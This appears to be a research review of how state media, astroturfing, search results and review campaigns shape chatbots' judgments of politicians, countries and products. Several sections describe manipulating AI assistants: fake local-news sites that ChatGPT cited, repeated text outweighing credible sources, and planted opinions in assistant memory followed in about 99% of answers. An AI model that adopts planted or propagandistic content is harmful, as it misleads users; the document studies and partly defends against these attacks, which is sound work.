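Commercial models answer questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if state media had influenced them. Their answers are still far from the official line. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in both languages. The evidence is stronger for institutions than for individual leaders.

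### Why language can stand in for state media

Since outsiders can't remove state media from a commercial model's training data, Waight and colleagues varied the language of the question. A model that answers in Chinese draws more on what it learned from Chinese text, which includes most Chinese state media. This is consistent with their Llama training experiment, in which scripted news changed the model's Chinese answers more than its English ones.

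If a model answers the same question more favourably in Chinese than in English, state media may be the reason. But Chinese and English text differ in many other ways, so the comparison needs controls.

### The same question in Chinese and English

In November 2023, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 a set of political questions in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language so that raters could compare two answers in the same language without knowing which came from the question asked in Chinese. Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, chose the answer that reflected more positively on its subject. On 70 questions about China, they chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

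The second figure shows that GPT-3.5 wasn't simply more positive in Chinese about everything. But that figure is an average. On some questions about other countries, most raters preferred the answer from Chinese, and on others most preferred the one from English, so language may still matter a good deal for a particular foreign leader.

Only 21 of the 70 questions about China concerned people, with seven each about Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping and Xi Jinping. These included whether each leader was a dictator and how to evaluate his legacy. The other 49 were about the country, its political system and institutions such as the Politburo.

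The researchers then used language models as judges, which let them test four models on 828 questions about six countries. GPT-4o judged the answers from OpenAI's models, and Claude 3 Opus judged those from Anthropic's. On questions about China, the answer from Chinese was the more favourable one in these shares of comparisons:

| Model | Answer from Chinese more favourable |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
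| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Waight and colleagues interpret this as an increase with model size, which is plausible because larger models memorise more of their training data. But neither company publishes the sizes of these models, and GPT-4o is also newer than GPT-3.5, so we can't separate the effect of size from that of other changes by comparing two pairs of models.

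On questions about Britain and the United States, the judges found no clear difference between the languages. On questions about Russia and North Korea, they preferred the Chinese-language answer in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, depending on the model and country. Chinese state media often defends other authoritarian governments, which could explain this.

### Questions from real users

People seldom ask a chatbot whether the Politburo is corrupt, so the researchers studied what they do ask in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. They estimate that about 1.7% of its Chinese-language conversations began with a request about Chinese politics. In nearly half of the political requests they examined, users asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and in about 30% they asked for information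 or an opinion. One user asked, "How do you evaluate Li Keqiang?", referring to China's former premier.

The researchers then repeated the language comparison with 822 WildChat requests and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model they tested was again more favourable in Chinese. This is the audit's most direct evidence about Xi, although the results don't separate questions about him from questions about the party.

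Some real requests already contain official language, such as one for text on how "Chinese-style modernization" advances the nation's rejuvenation. In Chinese, a request like this resembles the opening of a state media article, and a model may continue in the same style. An English translation is a weaker cue for that style, so some of the gap may come from the wording of the request. State media would still be influencing the model, but more in its style than in its judgment of Xi.

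### Press freedom in 37 countries

If control of the media causes the gap, other countries with controlled media should show it too. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers, such as Sweden, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. This excludes languages like Spanish and Arabic, in which no single government controls most of the text. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

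The less free a country's press, the more often models gave the more favourable answer in that country's own language. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language. Different measures of media freedom produced the same pattern.

The pattern was much weaker for political leaders. Free and unfree countries differed far less, and the Claude models' results stayed close to 50%. The researchers suggest that Claude tends to avoid judging political figures. The choice of politicians may also have contributed. For most countries, the researchers had GPT-4o name two leaders from the government and two from the opposition. State media praises government leaders and often attacks opposition leaders, so the two effects could partly cancel out in an average.

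### Newer models

The researchers repeated the language comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the study's companion website, all nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose answers from Chinese won only 59% of comparisons, has the smallest gap the page discusses. The model isn't necessarily neutral, because comparing languages misses a model that follows the official line in both. Its English answers already describe China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just", which leaves little room for the Chinese ones to be more favourable.

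*Cross-Model Audit* deals with this problem by comparing different models in the same language. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests, which gives each competitor a strength s:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength was about 40 times the average, so a judge would consider its answer more favourable to China than an average competitor's in about 40 out of 41 comparisons, or 98%.

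The pattern found across 37 countries also persists in GPT-5.5. Good Authority shows that the model's answers in a country's own language favour those in power more where the media is less free.

Unlike the original study, the replication used a panel of six judges for most models and dropped any question that a model refused to answer in either language. In the original, a refusal usually lost to a real answer, which could create a gap by itself. Dropping refusals avoids this but may remove the most sensitive questions. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions about the 37 countries, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5, so the two models' results no longer cover the same questions.

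### What else could cause the gap?

Translation is the easiest alternative explanation to test. If it makes answers sound flatter or warmer, the effect should largely cancel out, because the judge read an answer translated from Chinese in half of the comparisons and one translated from English in the other half. A Chinese word for "dictator" might also be milder than the English one, but then the gap should appear for leaders everywhere, since the questions about Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un used the same wording. On average it didn't, although the results for those questions were split, so wording could still matter in particular cases.

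A language model's judgments of political favourability are doubtful because it may have trained on the same state media, so human raters are the main safeguard. Their result for GPT-3.5 (75.3%) was close to GPT-4o's (72.6%), although the questions differed somewhat. The automated results barely changed when they were corrected with a sample of human labels, or when GPT-4o judged Claude's answers in the 37-country study. A judge's bias toward its own writing shouldn't distort the comparison much either, since both answers in a pair come from the same model. Human raters might still be able to tell which answer came from Chinese, because phrases such as "people's democracy" survive translation.

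Post-training is harder to rule out, because it can affect how models describe politicians. For *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had models write about 290 public figures, most of them American, and found that chatbots were more positive about those on the left. Base models leaned the same way but much less. If developers do most of their post-training in English, they may make a model balanced or critical in English but leave its Chinese answers closer to the training data. A chatbot trained to please its users might also treat Chinese as a sign that the user wants to hear good things about China.

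Both explanations predict a similar gap in other languages, regardless of how free the press is. A chatbot that flatters Chinese speakers should also flatter Danish speakers, yet the models were no more favourable to the freest countries in those countries' own languages. Post-training could still determine how much of an existing slant reaches the user. In the Llama experiment, the slant shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese.

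Waight and colleagues tested whether models are simply more positive in languages with little online text, many of which come from countries without a free press. When they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared, although languages from less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China. They also tested whether English might be the unusual language, for instance because English writers sympathise with free countries. The original pattern held when they compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English, in every case except Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

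None of these controls can remove sincere opinion. Many people who praise China's government in Chinese presumably mean it, and a model would learn from their praise as readily as from a scripted article. The results for free countries show that ordinary patriotism doesn't always produce a gap, but patriotism may be stronger in some countries than in others. Sincere opinion also isn't fully separate from state media, because people form their views partly from the news they read. The training experiment showed that scripted news can produce a slant like the one in commercial models, but it can't show how much of the commercial models' slant came from scripted news and how much from people who agree with it.

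Censorship presents a similar problem. Suppose people write 10 favourable and 10 critical texts about a leader. If censors delete eight of the critical ones, 10 of the remaining 12 texts are favourable, or 83%. If the censors delete nothing and the state publishes 40 favourable texts instead, 50 of the 60 texts are favourable, also 83%. A model that matches frequencies would learn the same preference from both collections, although the first contains no propaganda.

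Osmonbekov (2026), reporting on the study for Fortune, presents the findings as evidence that American models may not be immune to Chinese censorship, but the study's experiments mostly concern text that the state added. The 37-country audit can't separate the effects of censorship from those of added text, because governments that censor heavily also tend to promote their own message. The distinction matters a great deal for astroturfing, because a company or a mayor can pay for praise but usually can't delete everyone else's criticism. It hardly affects the broader claim that media control influences models, since censorship and promotion are both forms of control.

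### Changing only the name

Another way to measure a model's attitude to politicians is to keep the language and the sentence the same and change only the name. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, did this with 984 politicians and 16 open models, as well as with countries and companies. One sentence was: "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties." The model must label the sentence, and the correct label is "conflict of interest" whoever X is. If the model's confidence in that label depends on the name, it is using something it learned about the person.

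The first step turns the model's probabilities into a score:

s = Σ weight(label) × P(label | sentence with this name)

Suppose there are two labels, "conflict of interest" with a weight of −1 and "no misconduct" with a weight of +1. When the sentence names the invented Mayor Tarrant, the model gives the labels probabilities of 90% and 10%, so s is −0.90 + 0.10 = −0.80. When it names her rival, the probabilities are 97.5% and 2.5%, so s is −0.95.

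The second step compares each score with the scores of all the other politicians in the same sentence:

δ = (s − mean) / standard deviation

If the mean is −0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.05, Tarrant gets +2 and her rival gets −1. A politician's final score is the average δ over about 1,000 sentences for each of four tasks: sentiment, leadership, policy intentions and misconduct.

In this example, the model chose the correct label for both politicians. A δ of +2 means Tarrant's score is unusual compared with other politicians', even though the difference in probability is small. The published scores therefore don't show how often a name led the model to a wrong answer.

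Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's former prime minister, had the highest average (+0.55) and Donald Trump the lowest (−0.87). Politicians from the centre to the left averaged +0.040, and those on the right and far right averaged −0.052. Women scored higher than men. On the leadership task, however, far-right politicians did slightly better than the others.

Larger models had stronger preferences, with an average absolute score of 0.105 compared with 0.076 for smaller ones. The Nature study's two pairs of commercial models show a similar pattern, but the two studies' measures differ too much for one result to confirm the other.

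Elbouanani and colleagues also report that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, weakened the preferences without changing their direction. The average fell from 0.432 in base models to 0.346 in tuned ones. But the paper gives the same two numbers for variation between languages, so at least one pair may be a mistake. The result also seems to contradict Rozado's finding that base models had a milder slant than tuned ones, possibly because Rozado's test used free text, which base models write poorly. Rozado warns that incoherent writing may have hidden some of their slant.

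### Do the two audits contradict each other?

Elbouanani and colleagues ran their test in English, Chinese and Russian, and concluded that Chinese and Russian prompts don't reduce the models' preference for the West. Preferences were weaker in both languages than in English, but were in the same direction. This seems at first to conflict with the finding that models are more favorable to China's leaders when prompted in Chinese.

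The findings mostly don't conflict, because the audits make different comparisons. Waight and colleagues compare a model's answer about Xi in Chinese with its answer about Xi in English. The name-swapping audit compares politicians, countries or companies with one another within each language. Xi could get more favorable answers in Chinese than in English and still rank below Ardern in both. If switching to Chinese raised every politician's raw score by the same amount, the second step of the formula would remove the increase.

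The tasks also differ. In the name-swapping audit, the model only classifies evidence given in a sentence, while in the *Nature* study it answers questions about Xi and has to supply both the facts and the verdict. A model could repeat official praise when asked about Xi and still recognise a conflict of interest described in a sentence. The audit did not test free text or closed commercial models.

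The two studies may still directly contradict each other on China. Elbouanani and colleagues write that Chinese and Russian entities scored lower in their own languages than in English. Russian entities averaged −0.031 in Russian and 0.001 in English. Waight and colleagues never asked about Russia in Russian, so their results can't conflict with this. For Chinese entities, Elbouanani and colleagues report 0.021 and −0.054. If these are in the same order as the Russian figures, the score was higher in Chinese, which contradicts their written claim and agrees with the *Nature* study. The averages also appear to combine politicians with countries and companies, so they are weak evidence about Chinese leaders. Running both tests on the same models, with only Chinese leaders' names, would settle the question.

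### What a correlation with training data can establish

Elbouanani and colleagues suspect that training data caused the preferences they found, but they didn't examine any. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared three families of open models with the text used to train them. They had language models classify large random samples of documents from each corpus. Every pretraining corpus had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

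For eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, they then calculated each corpus's stance:

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

A corpus with 700 documents in favour of a larger welfare state and 300 against would score 0.4. To get comparable scores for the models, the researchers asked them to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting guides. They reworded the statements and repeated the questions until they had 2,160 answers to each.

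The stances of models and datasets were closely related, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The correlation was already strong in the base version of Olmo 3 (0.92), so post-training alone can't explain it. But each correlation rests on only eight issues, and five of the seven model-dataset pairs in the average come from the Olmo 3 family. For Pythia, an older model, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

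A high correlation means that a model tends to support the policies that its training text supports most. It doesn't identify which text was responsible, because the corpora resemble one another so closely. On average, the stances of two pretraining corpora had a correlation of 0.96. If a model's correlation with its own corpus is 0.92, and that corpus's correlation with another is 0.96, then the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least:

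0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²) × (1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77

The model would therefore appear to match a corpus it was never trained on. Ceron and colleagues report an association and don't claim that changing the data would change the models by a corresponding amount.

Likewise, if a model's view of Tarrant matches the praise in its corpus, the cause could be the paid comments, comments from sincere admirers, or news articles that both groups of commenters had read. A correlation can rule out some explanations, as when a model's view is the opposite of the prevailing view in its corpus. To show that the paid comments were the cause, a researcher would have to identify them and train a second model without them.

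## Does a chatbot's view of a person come from its training or from a web search?

A chatbot's view of a person can come from either, and readers can rarely tell which from the wording of an answer. Where outsiders have caught chatbots using campaign sites, the evidence mostly points to web search. The best-known audits tested chatbots with search on, so they are poor evidence of what the models learned in training.

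### The same answer from different sources

Suppose a chatbot says that Mayor Tarrant, a fictional mayor, is honest. The model may have learned this from paid comments in its training data, or it may have paraphrased a page from the astroturfing campaign that it had just found through a web search. It may also have guessed, since most text about small-town mayors is polite.

When a chatbot praises someone because of a page it found in a web search, the search company can stop this by dropping the page from its results. Only the developer can correct praise that the model learned in training, and that praise may return in the next model.

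Many chatbots search for some questions and not for others. If r is the share of questions for which a chatbot searches, then:

P(praise) = r × P(praise | search) + (1 − r) × P(praise | no search)

Suppose the chatbot searches for 80% of questions about Tarrant and praises her in 90% of those answers, because the campaign's pages rank well. Without a search, it praises her 40% of the time. The overall rate of praise is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. If the search company drops the pages and the rate in searched answers falls to 40%, the overall rate falls to 40% too. A tester can get the 40% figure without waiting for that by switching search off, and can attribute the other 40 percentage points to search.

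Training still matters when search is on, because the weights learned in training determine what the model does with the pages it retrieves. For example, one model may repeat a claim as fact, while another may add that only the mayor's office has made it.

### Kevin Roose's bad reputation

An early case involved Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. In February 2023 he published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, using the name Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. In August 2024 he wrote that other companies' chatbots were now hostile to him too. For example, a version of Meta's Llama 3 had answered a question about him with a long rant.

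Roose suspected that the models had trained on the many articles about Sydney and had learned to associate his name with its downfall. That is plausible, especially for Llama, which doesn't search the web by itself. But he couldn't confirm it, because he couldn't inspect the training data or test a model that had trained without those articles.

He did show that such answers can change quickly. After he added flattering text to his own website, some chatbots described him more warmly, and some cited the site. The new answers almost certainly came from search, so we can't tell from them where the earlier hostility came from.

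### Election sites posing as local news

The dates are clearer in a case that NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported on 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), NPR found ten sites that look like local newspapers, each promoting one Democrat in a close race for the US House of Representatives. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Michigan candidate Sean McCann.

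The ten belong to a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified. All of them date from 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. NPR couldn't find out who registered them. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement, and one of the candidates said she didn't know who was behind the sites. Most of the sites are openly partisan, but they are astroturfing because they hide their sponsor and pose as separate newsrooms. CJR's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024), about a similar site that promoted Democrats, noted that the tactic had been more common among conservative groups.

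NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search engine 37 questions on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district care about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Beacon. Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven questions.

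The sites were five weeks old, so ChatGPT almost certainly found them by searching. VisionHeight had seen at least one of them on Google's first results page in early October, but none appeared there in NPR's tests. Google told NPR it had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action". OpenAI said it acts on issues people bring to its attention, but when NPR then ran one query five more times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

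All five of those answers cited the Beacon, but only some credited McCann with the most detailed plan. The test doesn't show how ChatGPT would have ranked him without the Beacon, and he may really have the most detailed plan. NPR also asked each of the original questions only once, so the count of 19 could easily have been a few higher or lower.

The network's articles may reach chatbot answers through training as well as search. The sites explicitly allow many AI companies' crawlers, so the articles could end up in training data and remain there after the election.

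### Why audits report 5%, 33% and 70%

Several audits have measured how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. They test claims about events more often than judgments of people, but their very different results show how much a result depends on the choice of questions.

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network. The network had about 150 sites and had spread at least 207 provably false claims, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. Gizmodo reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. It also wrote that the models had incorporated Pravda's articles, but a test of chatbot answers can't establish that. Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the network's English site four months earlier, so the chatbots more likely found the claims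 through search, although AI companies also run their own crawlers.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions each, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support the claim. Most of the other 30 included a warning about the claim, but about a third presented Pravda's version as one of a set of conflicting reports.

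The 416 answers came from 13 questions, each answered 32 times. Three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked a question again, so the repeated answers add little evidence, and the sample size is effectively 13.

The highest figures come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit. The group built its questions from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream news hardly covers. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

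But a chatbot can repeat a claim without endorsing it. When the testers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. The audit still counted such answers as repeating the claim. Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. As shares of all 128 answers, that is about 20% for Claude (0.70 × 0.28) and 34% for Mistral (0.71 × 0.48).

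| Audit | Questions about | Systems | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Ten chatbots | Repeating the claim | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mix of well-known and obscure false claims | Four chatbots | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same | The same | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
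| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Claude, Mistral | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70%, 71% |
| Global Disinformation Index | The same | The same | Presenting the claim as true | 20%, 34% |

The choice of questions makes a large difference even within one audit. Alyukov and colleagues asked the same chatbots different kinds of questions on the same day. Three questions concerned claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited a Pravda site. For five questions from NewsGuard's audit, 14 of 160 answers (9%) cited one. For five more about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, 20 of 160 (12.5%) did. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately asked about claims that few reliable sources had covered, so it should have found more repetition.

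Differences in scoring explain another part of the gap. Counting only claims that the model presented as true cuts the Global Disinformation Index's figures by half or more, though they remain well above 5%. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard mixed up claims the chatbot repeated with claims it flagged as disinformation, and that NewsGuard didn't publish its full questions or scoring rules. NewsGuard did count debunks separately, so the complaint presumably concerns answers that both repeated a claim and cast doubt on it. Nobody outside NewsGuard can recalculate the 33% without the answers.

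The rate of repeating false information also varied by chatbot, from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's chatbot in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, according to the technology news site The Decoder. An average over ten chatbots depends heavily on which ten are included. Claude repeated the least false information in all seven audits that NewsGuard published after Claude gained web access in March 2025. Its 70% in the later audit doesn't necessarily mean it got worse, because the questions were harder and answers with warnings counted too.

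In an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots rejected about 75% of the false claims. They repeated the claim or gave no answer at most about 25% of the time, compared with 52% in March 2025. This difference measures progress only if both tests used similar claims and the same chatbots. The percentages also don't estimate how often ordinary users get false answers, because the auditors picked questions likely to produce them.

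Alyukov and colleagues conclude that their results reflect data voids and not deliberate "grooming" of models. Their evidence for data voids is good, but both explanations could be true, since a campaign that floods the web would have the most effect where little else exists. The researchers reply that Pravda's sites copy pro-Kremlin material in bulk and don't concentrate on neglected subjects. This makes it less likely that the network targets data voids, but it could still fill them by accident. The study also can't rule out an effect through training, because links in an answer come from search.

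Counting the links in a chatbot's answers can miss some effects of web search. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude searched the web in two ways and only one of them produced citations, so the testers had to read the answers to find out which sources it had used.

### Tests with search switched off

The simplest way to separate the effects of training and search is to ask the same question with the search tool on and off. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) does this for political questions in several languages. In two of three test rounds without search, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus correctly confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian. The model had no web pages to draw on, so the contradiction must come from its training and some random variation in its answers.

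Search results also differ by language. In the same project, Russian state or state-linked media appeared among the search results for 14 of 98 Russian answers and for none of the matching English ones. Policy Genome warns that this doesn't prove the models read or used those pages.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a much larger study, found the same pattern in the citations of four AI search assistants. It analysed 18,263 of their answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate didn't rise as the election approached. The researchers think the differences come mainly from how the assistants retrieve pages. A question in Russian naturally matches pages in Russian, so search results alone could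 explain why a chatbot with search on describes a politician more favourably in one language than in another. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama is better evidence about training, because that model had no search tool.

The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a benchmark in which the Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives to 60 models in three languages. The models had to answer without web search or other tools, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), so the benchmark tests what they learned in training. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third.

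This fits the finding that Mistral presented more false claims as true when search was on. It suggests that training affects how sceptically a model handles the pages it finds. However, a Claude model did the scoring, and models may give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. Disinformation experts had checked its scoring, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Blocking a campaign's sites from search, the obvious correction, may not remove the claim from a chatbot's answers. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34. The sample is too small to detect a modest effect. Other sites may also have repeated the claim, or the wording of the question may have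 been enough to prompt agreement.

### People with little coverage

Most people's names are data voids. A search for a head of government finds thousands of independent reports, while a search for Mayor Tarrant might find the town hall's website, two local news stories and whatever the campaign has published. If the search tool passes five pages to the model and three are the campaign's, the campaign has written most of the pages the model receives about her, however small its share of the whole web.

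False claims also create voids, because newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen, such as an army not capturing a particular village. They wouldn't report that Tarrant hadn't taken a bribe nobody had heard of. The pages that best match a question about the bribe may therefore all allege it, and a chatbot that looks for the closest match will find them well before any page that gives a reason to doubt the claim.

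NPR's results for very minor politicians are what one would expect from this. One site in the network, the Wolverine State Report, covered five city council candidates in Michigan, and ChatGPT cited it every time NPR asked about them. Five is a small sample, but there can't have been much other coverage of these candidates.

Data voids can exist even for famous people when the question is obscure enough. In March 2026, fake videos showed the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) later asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally known artists had criticised Pashinyan. Of the 24 answers, 11 were a confident yes.

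The reporters treat these answers as results of the fake campaign, but at least one may be a guess. Answering in Russian, Claude gave the Armenian-American singer Serj Tankian as its main example. The reporters couldn't find any such criticism by him. The videos they describe showed other musicians, so neither training on the videos nor finding them in a search would explain why Claude named him.

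### Repeated text and reader comments

When retrieved pages contradict each other, repetition can outweigh a better source. *Whose Facts Win?* tested this by giving 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, each with an invented source. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the model's choice:

preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

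If a model gives the town register's birth year for Tarrant a 50% probability when no sources are named and a 65% probability when they are, its preference for the register is 15 percentage points. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users.

Then the researchers gave the models conflicting versions from a government agency and a social media user, and included the user's version twice. All 13 models now favoured the user's version, with an average shift of 30 points. Repeating the text mattered far more than adding a second supporter. The shift was 34 points when two users each had their own copy of the same text, but only 6 points when both names appeared above a single copy, and in that case the models still favoured the government's version.

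Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking. Extra training combined with an instruction to consider credibility worked better, reducing the effect in one small model by up to 79%. All these tests used multiple-choice questions about plain facts such as dates, so repeated praise might have a larger or smaller effect.

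The result matters for networks of sister sites that republish one another's articles. Developers remove many duplicates before training, but a search tool may still return several copies of one article from different addresses. Removing the extra copies before the model reads them would help. The researchers caution that this is harder on the real web than in their experiment, and that any such filter should take into account which source each copy comes from.

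Reader comments seem to have much less influence if a model comes across them among many others. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027) tested AI assistants that summarise social media for their users, with planted comments about 115 public figures in 100 electoral contests. When one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the comments in an ordinary feed, only 13% of its later answers favoured the candidate the comments supported. Without any planted comments, six small models gave the answer the planters wanted about 18% of the time on average across all topics, so the comments may not have influenced DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

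The result was very different when the planted opinions were in an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations and rereads before answering. At least 99% of the six small models' answers about public figures then followed the planted opinion. Getting an opinion into that memory is much harder than posting a comment, so the 99% figure doesn't show what an ordinary comment campaign could achieve.

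A model's training offers some protection against misleading notes. When the stored notes supported conspiracy theories about historical events, 28% of answers agreed with them. The figure rose to 63% after the researchers replaced the recognisable names with invented ones. The protection is probably weaker for a little-known mayor, whose name is closer to an invented one than to a famous one.

An opinion saved as a note in an assistant's memory can outlast the page it came from, even though the model's weights never change. The opinion affects only one user's assistant, and deleting the note removes it. Seo and colleagues also tested a filter that checks new notes before the assistant saves them. It caught 98.4% of the planted notes about public figures but wrongly flagged 5.6% of neutral comments.

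## Do review campaigns change how models judge films, books and products?

No published study appears to have tested whether a documented review campaign changed what a model learned, so the evidence is indirect. Language models tend to choose films that critics admire over films that merely sold many tickets, which suggests that a large volume of text isn't enough by itself to make a model favour a film. They also favour familiar brands, but mainly when the products look equally good.

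### Paid reviews and protest reviews

Unlike paid fake reviews, review bombing usually isn't astroturfing. In a review bombing, many users post negative reviews of a game, film or book within a short time, often after agreeing on a forum to do so. The campaign is coordinated, but it has no hidden sponsor, and most participants seem to mean what they write.

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Fake online reviews research* (2023) provides the best measured estimate of fake reviews, 11% to 15% of reviews in three product categories, including consumer electronics. The researchers trained a detector on reviews that sellers had bought in private Facebook groups, then ran it on 2.1 million reviews from nine shopping platforms. Nobody knows which of those reviews are fake, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the detector's.

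The detector's most useful clue was whether products had reviewers in common. Wording helped less, because people who write fake reviews have learned to imitate genuine ones. Language models are usually trained on only the wording. Even when researchers ask them directly, models are poor judges of reviews. *Represented but misread*, a 2026 study of how post-training changes models' answers, tested whether models could spot deceptive hotel reviews. Post-trained models called the reviews truthful 83% to 92% of the time. The base models tended to judge positive reviews truthful more often than negative ones, which would help sellers who buy positive reviews.

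The largest count of review bombing is in *Defusing the Bomb* (Ribeiro, 2026), a dissertation on Steam, the biggest online shop for PC games. Ribeiro collected 103.7 million reviews and confirmed 89 episodes among the 118 games that Steam had flagged for unusual review activity. Users posted 292,916 reviews during these episodes, 0.28% of the total. The abstract gives a figure of 11.8 million, but that is every review the 89 games ever received.

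The smaller figure is flawed too, because it includes favourable reviews that happened to appear during an attack and omits campaigns that Steam didn't flag. In 2024, Helldivers 2 received more than 200,000 negative reviews within days after Sony told players to link a PlayStation account. These can't be in Ribeiro's total, because 2022 and 2023 alone account for 208,590 of the 292,916. Steam flags only reviews it considers off-topic, which may explain the omission.

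Attacks also vary widely in their share of a game's reviews. Feed the Cups received 7,752 reviews in about a month, nearly 60% of its total, while the 898 reviews in the Halo Infinite episode made up 0.25% of that game's total. The participants were mostly established players, with slightly more hours in the game than other reviewers. Another 16 of the flagged games had mostly positive reviews, often linked to incentives or commissions. Ribeiro excluded them because they weren't attacks, but they are closer to astroturfing than the episodes that remained.

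### How much review text reaches a corpus?

The 25 websites that contribute the most text to C4, the older Google corpus, include Booking.com, which carries hotel reviews, but not Amazon, IMDb, Goodreads, Metacritic, Yelp or Steam. They also include the New York Times, the Guardian, the Los Angeles Times and other newspapers that employ professional critics, so a model trained on C4 learns from plenty of professional reviews.

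A review site outside the top 25 may still be in the corpus. Willison (2023) used a Washington Post tool for looking up any site in C4 and found his personal blog ranked 106,649th. But a site's share of a corpus doesn't show how much of that text is reviews. *Organize the Web* (2025) presents software that labels pages in a corpus by topic and format, which researchers could use to count review pages before and after quality filtering.

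It is less clear which review sites keep AI crawlers out. 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* reports that website owners block OpenAI's crawlers most often and overlook many other crawlers. A review site that blocks only OpenAI could still end up in a training set through Common Crawl. Some sites sell access instead. Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026) describes a deal for retrieval rather than training, in which ChatGPT will show Yelp's reviews and ratings in its answers, with links to Yelp.

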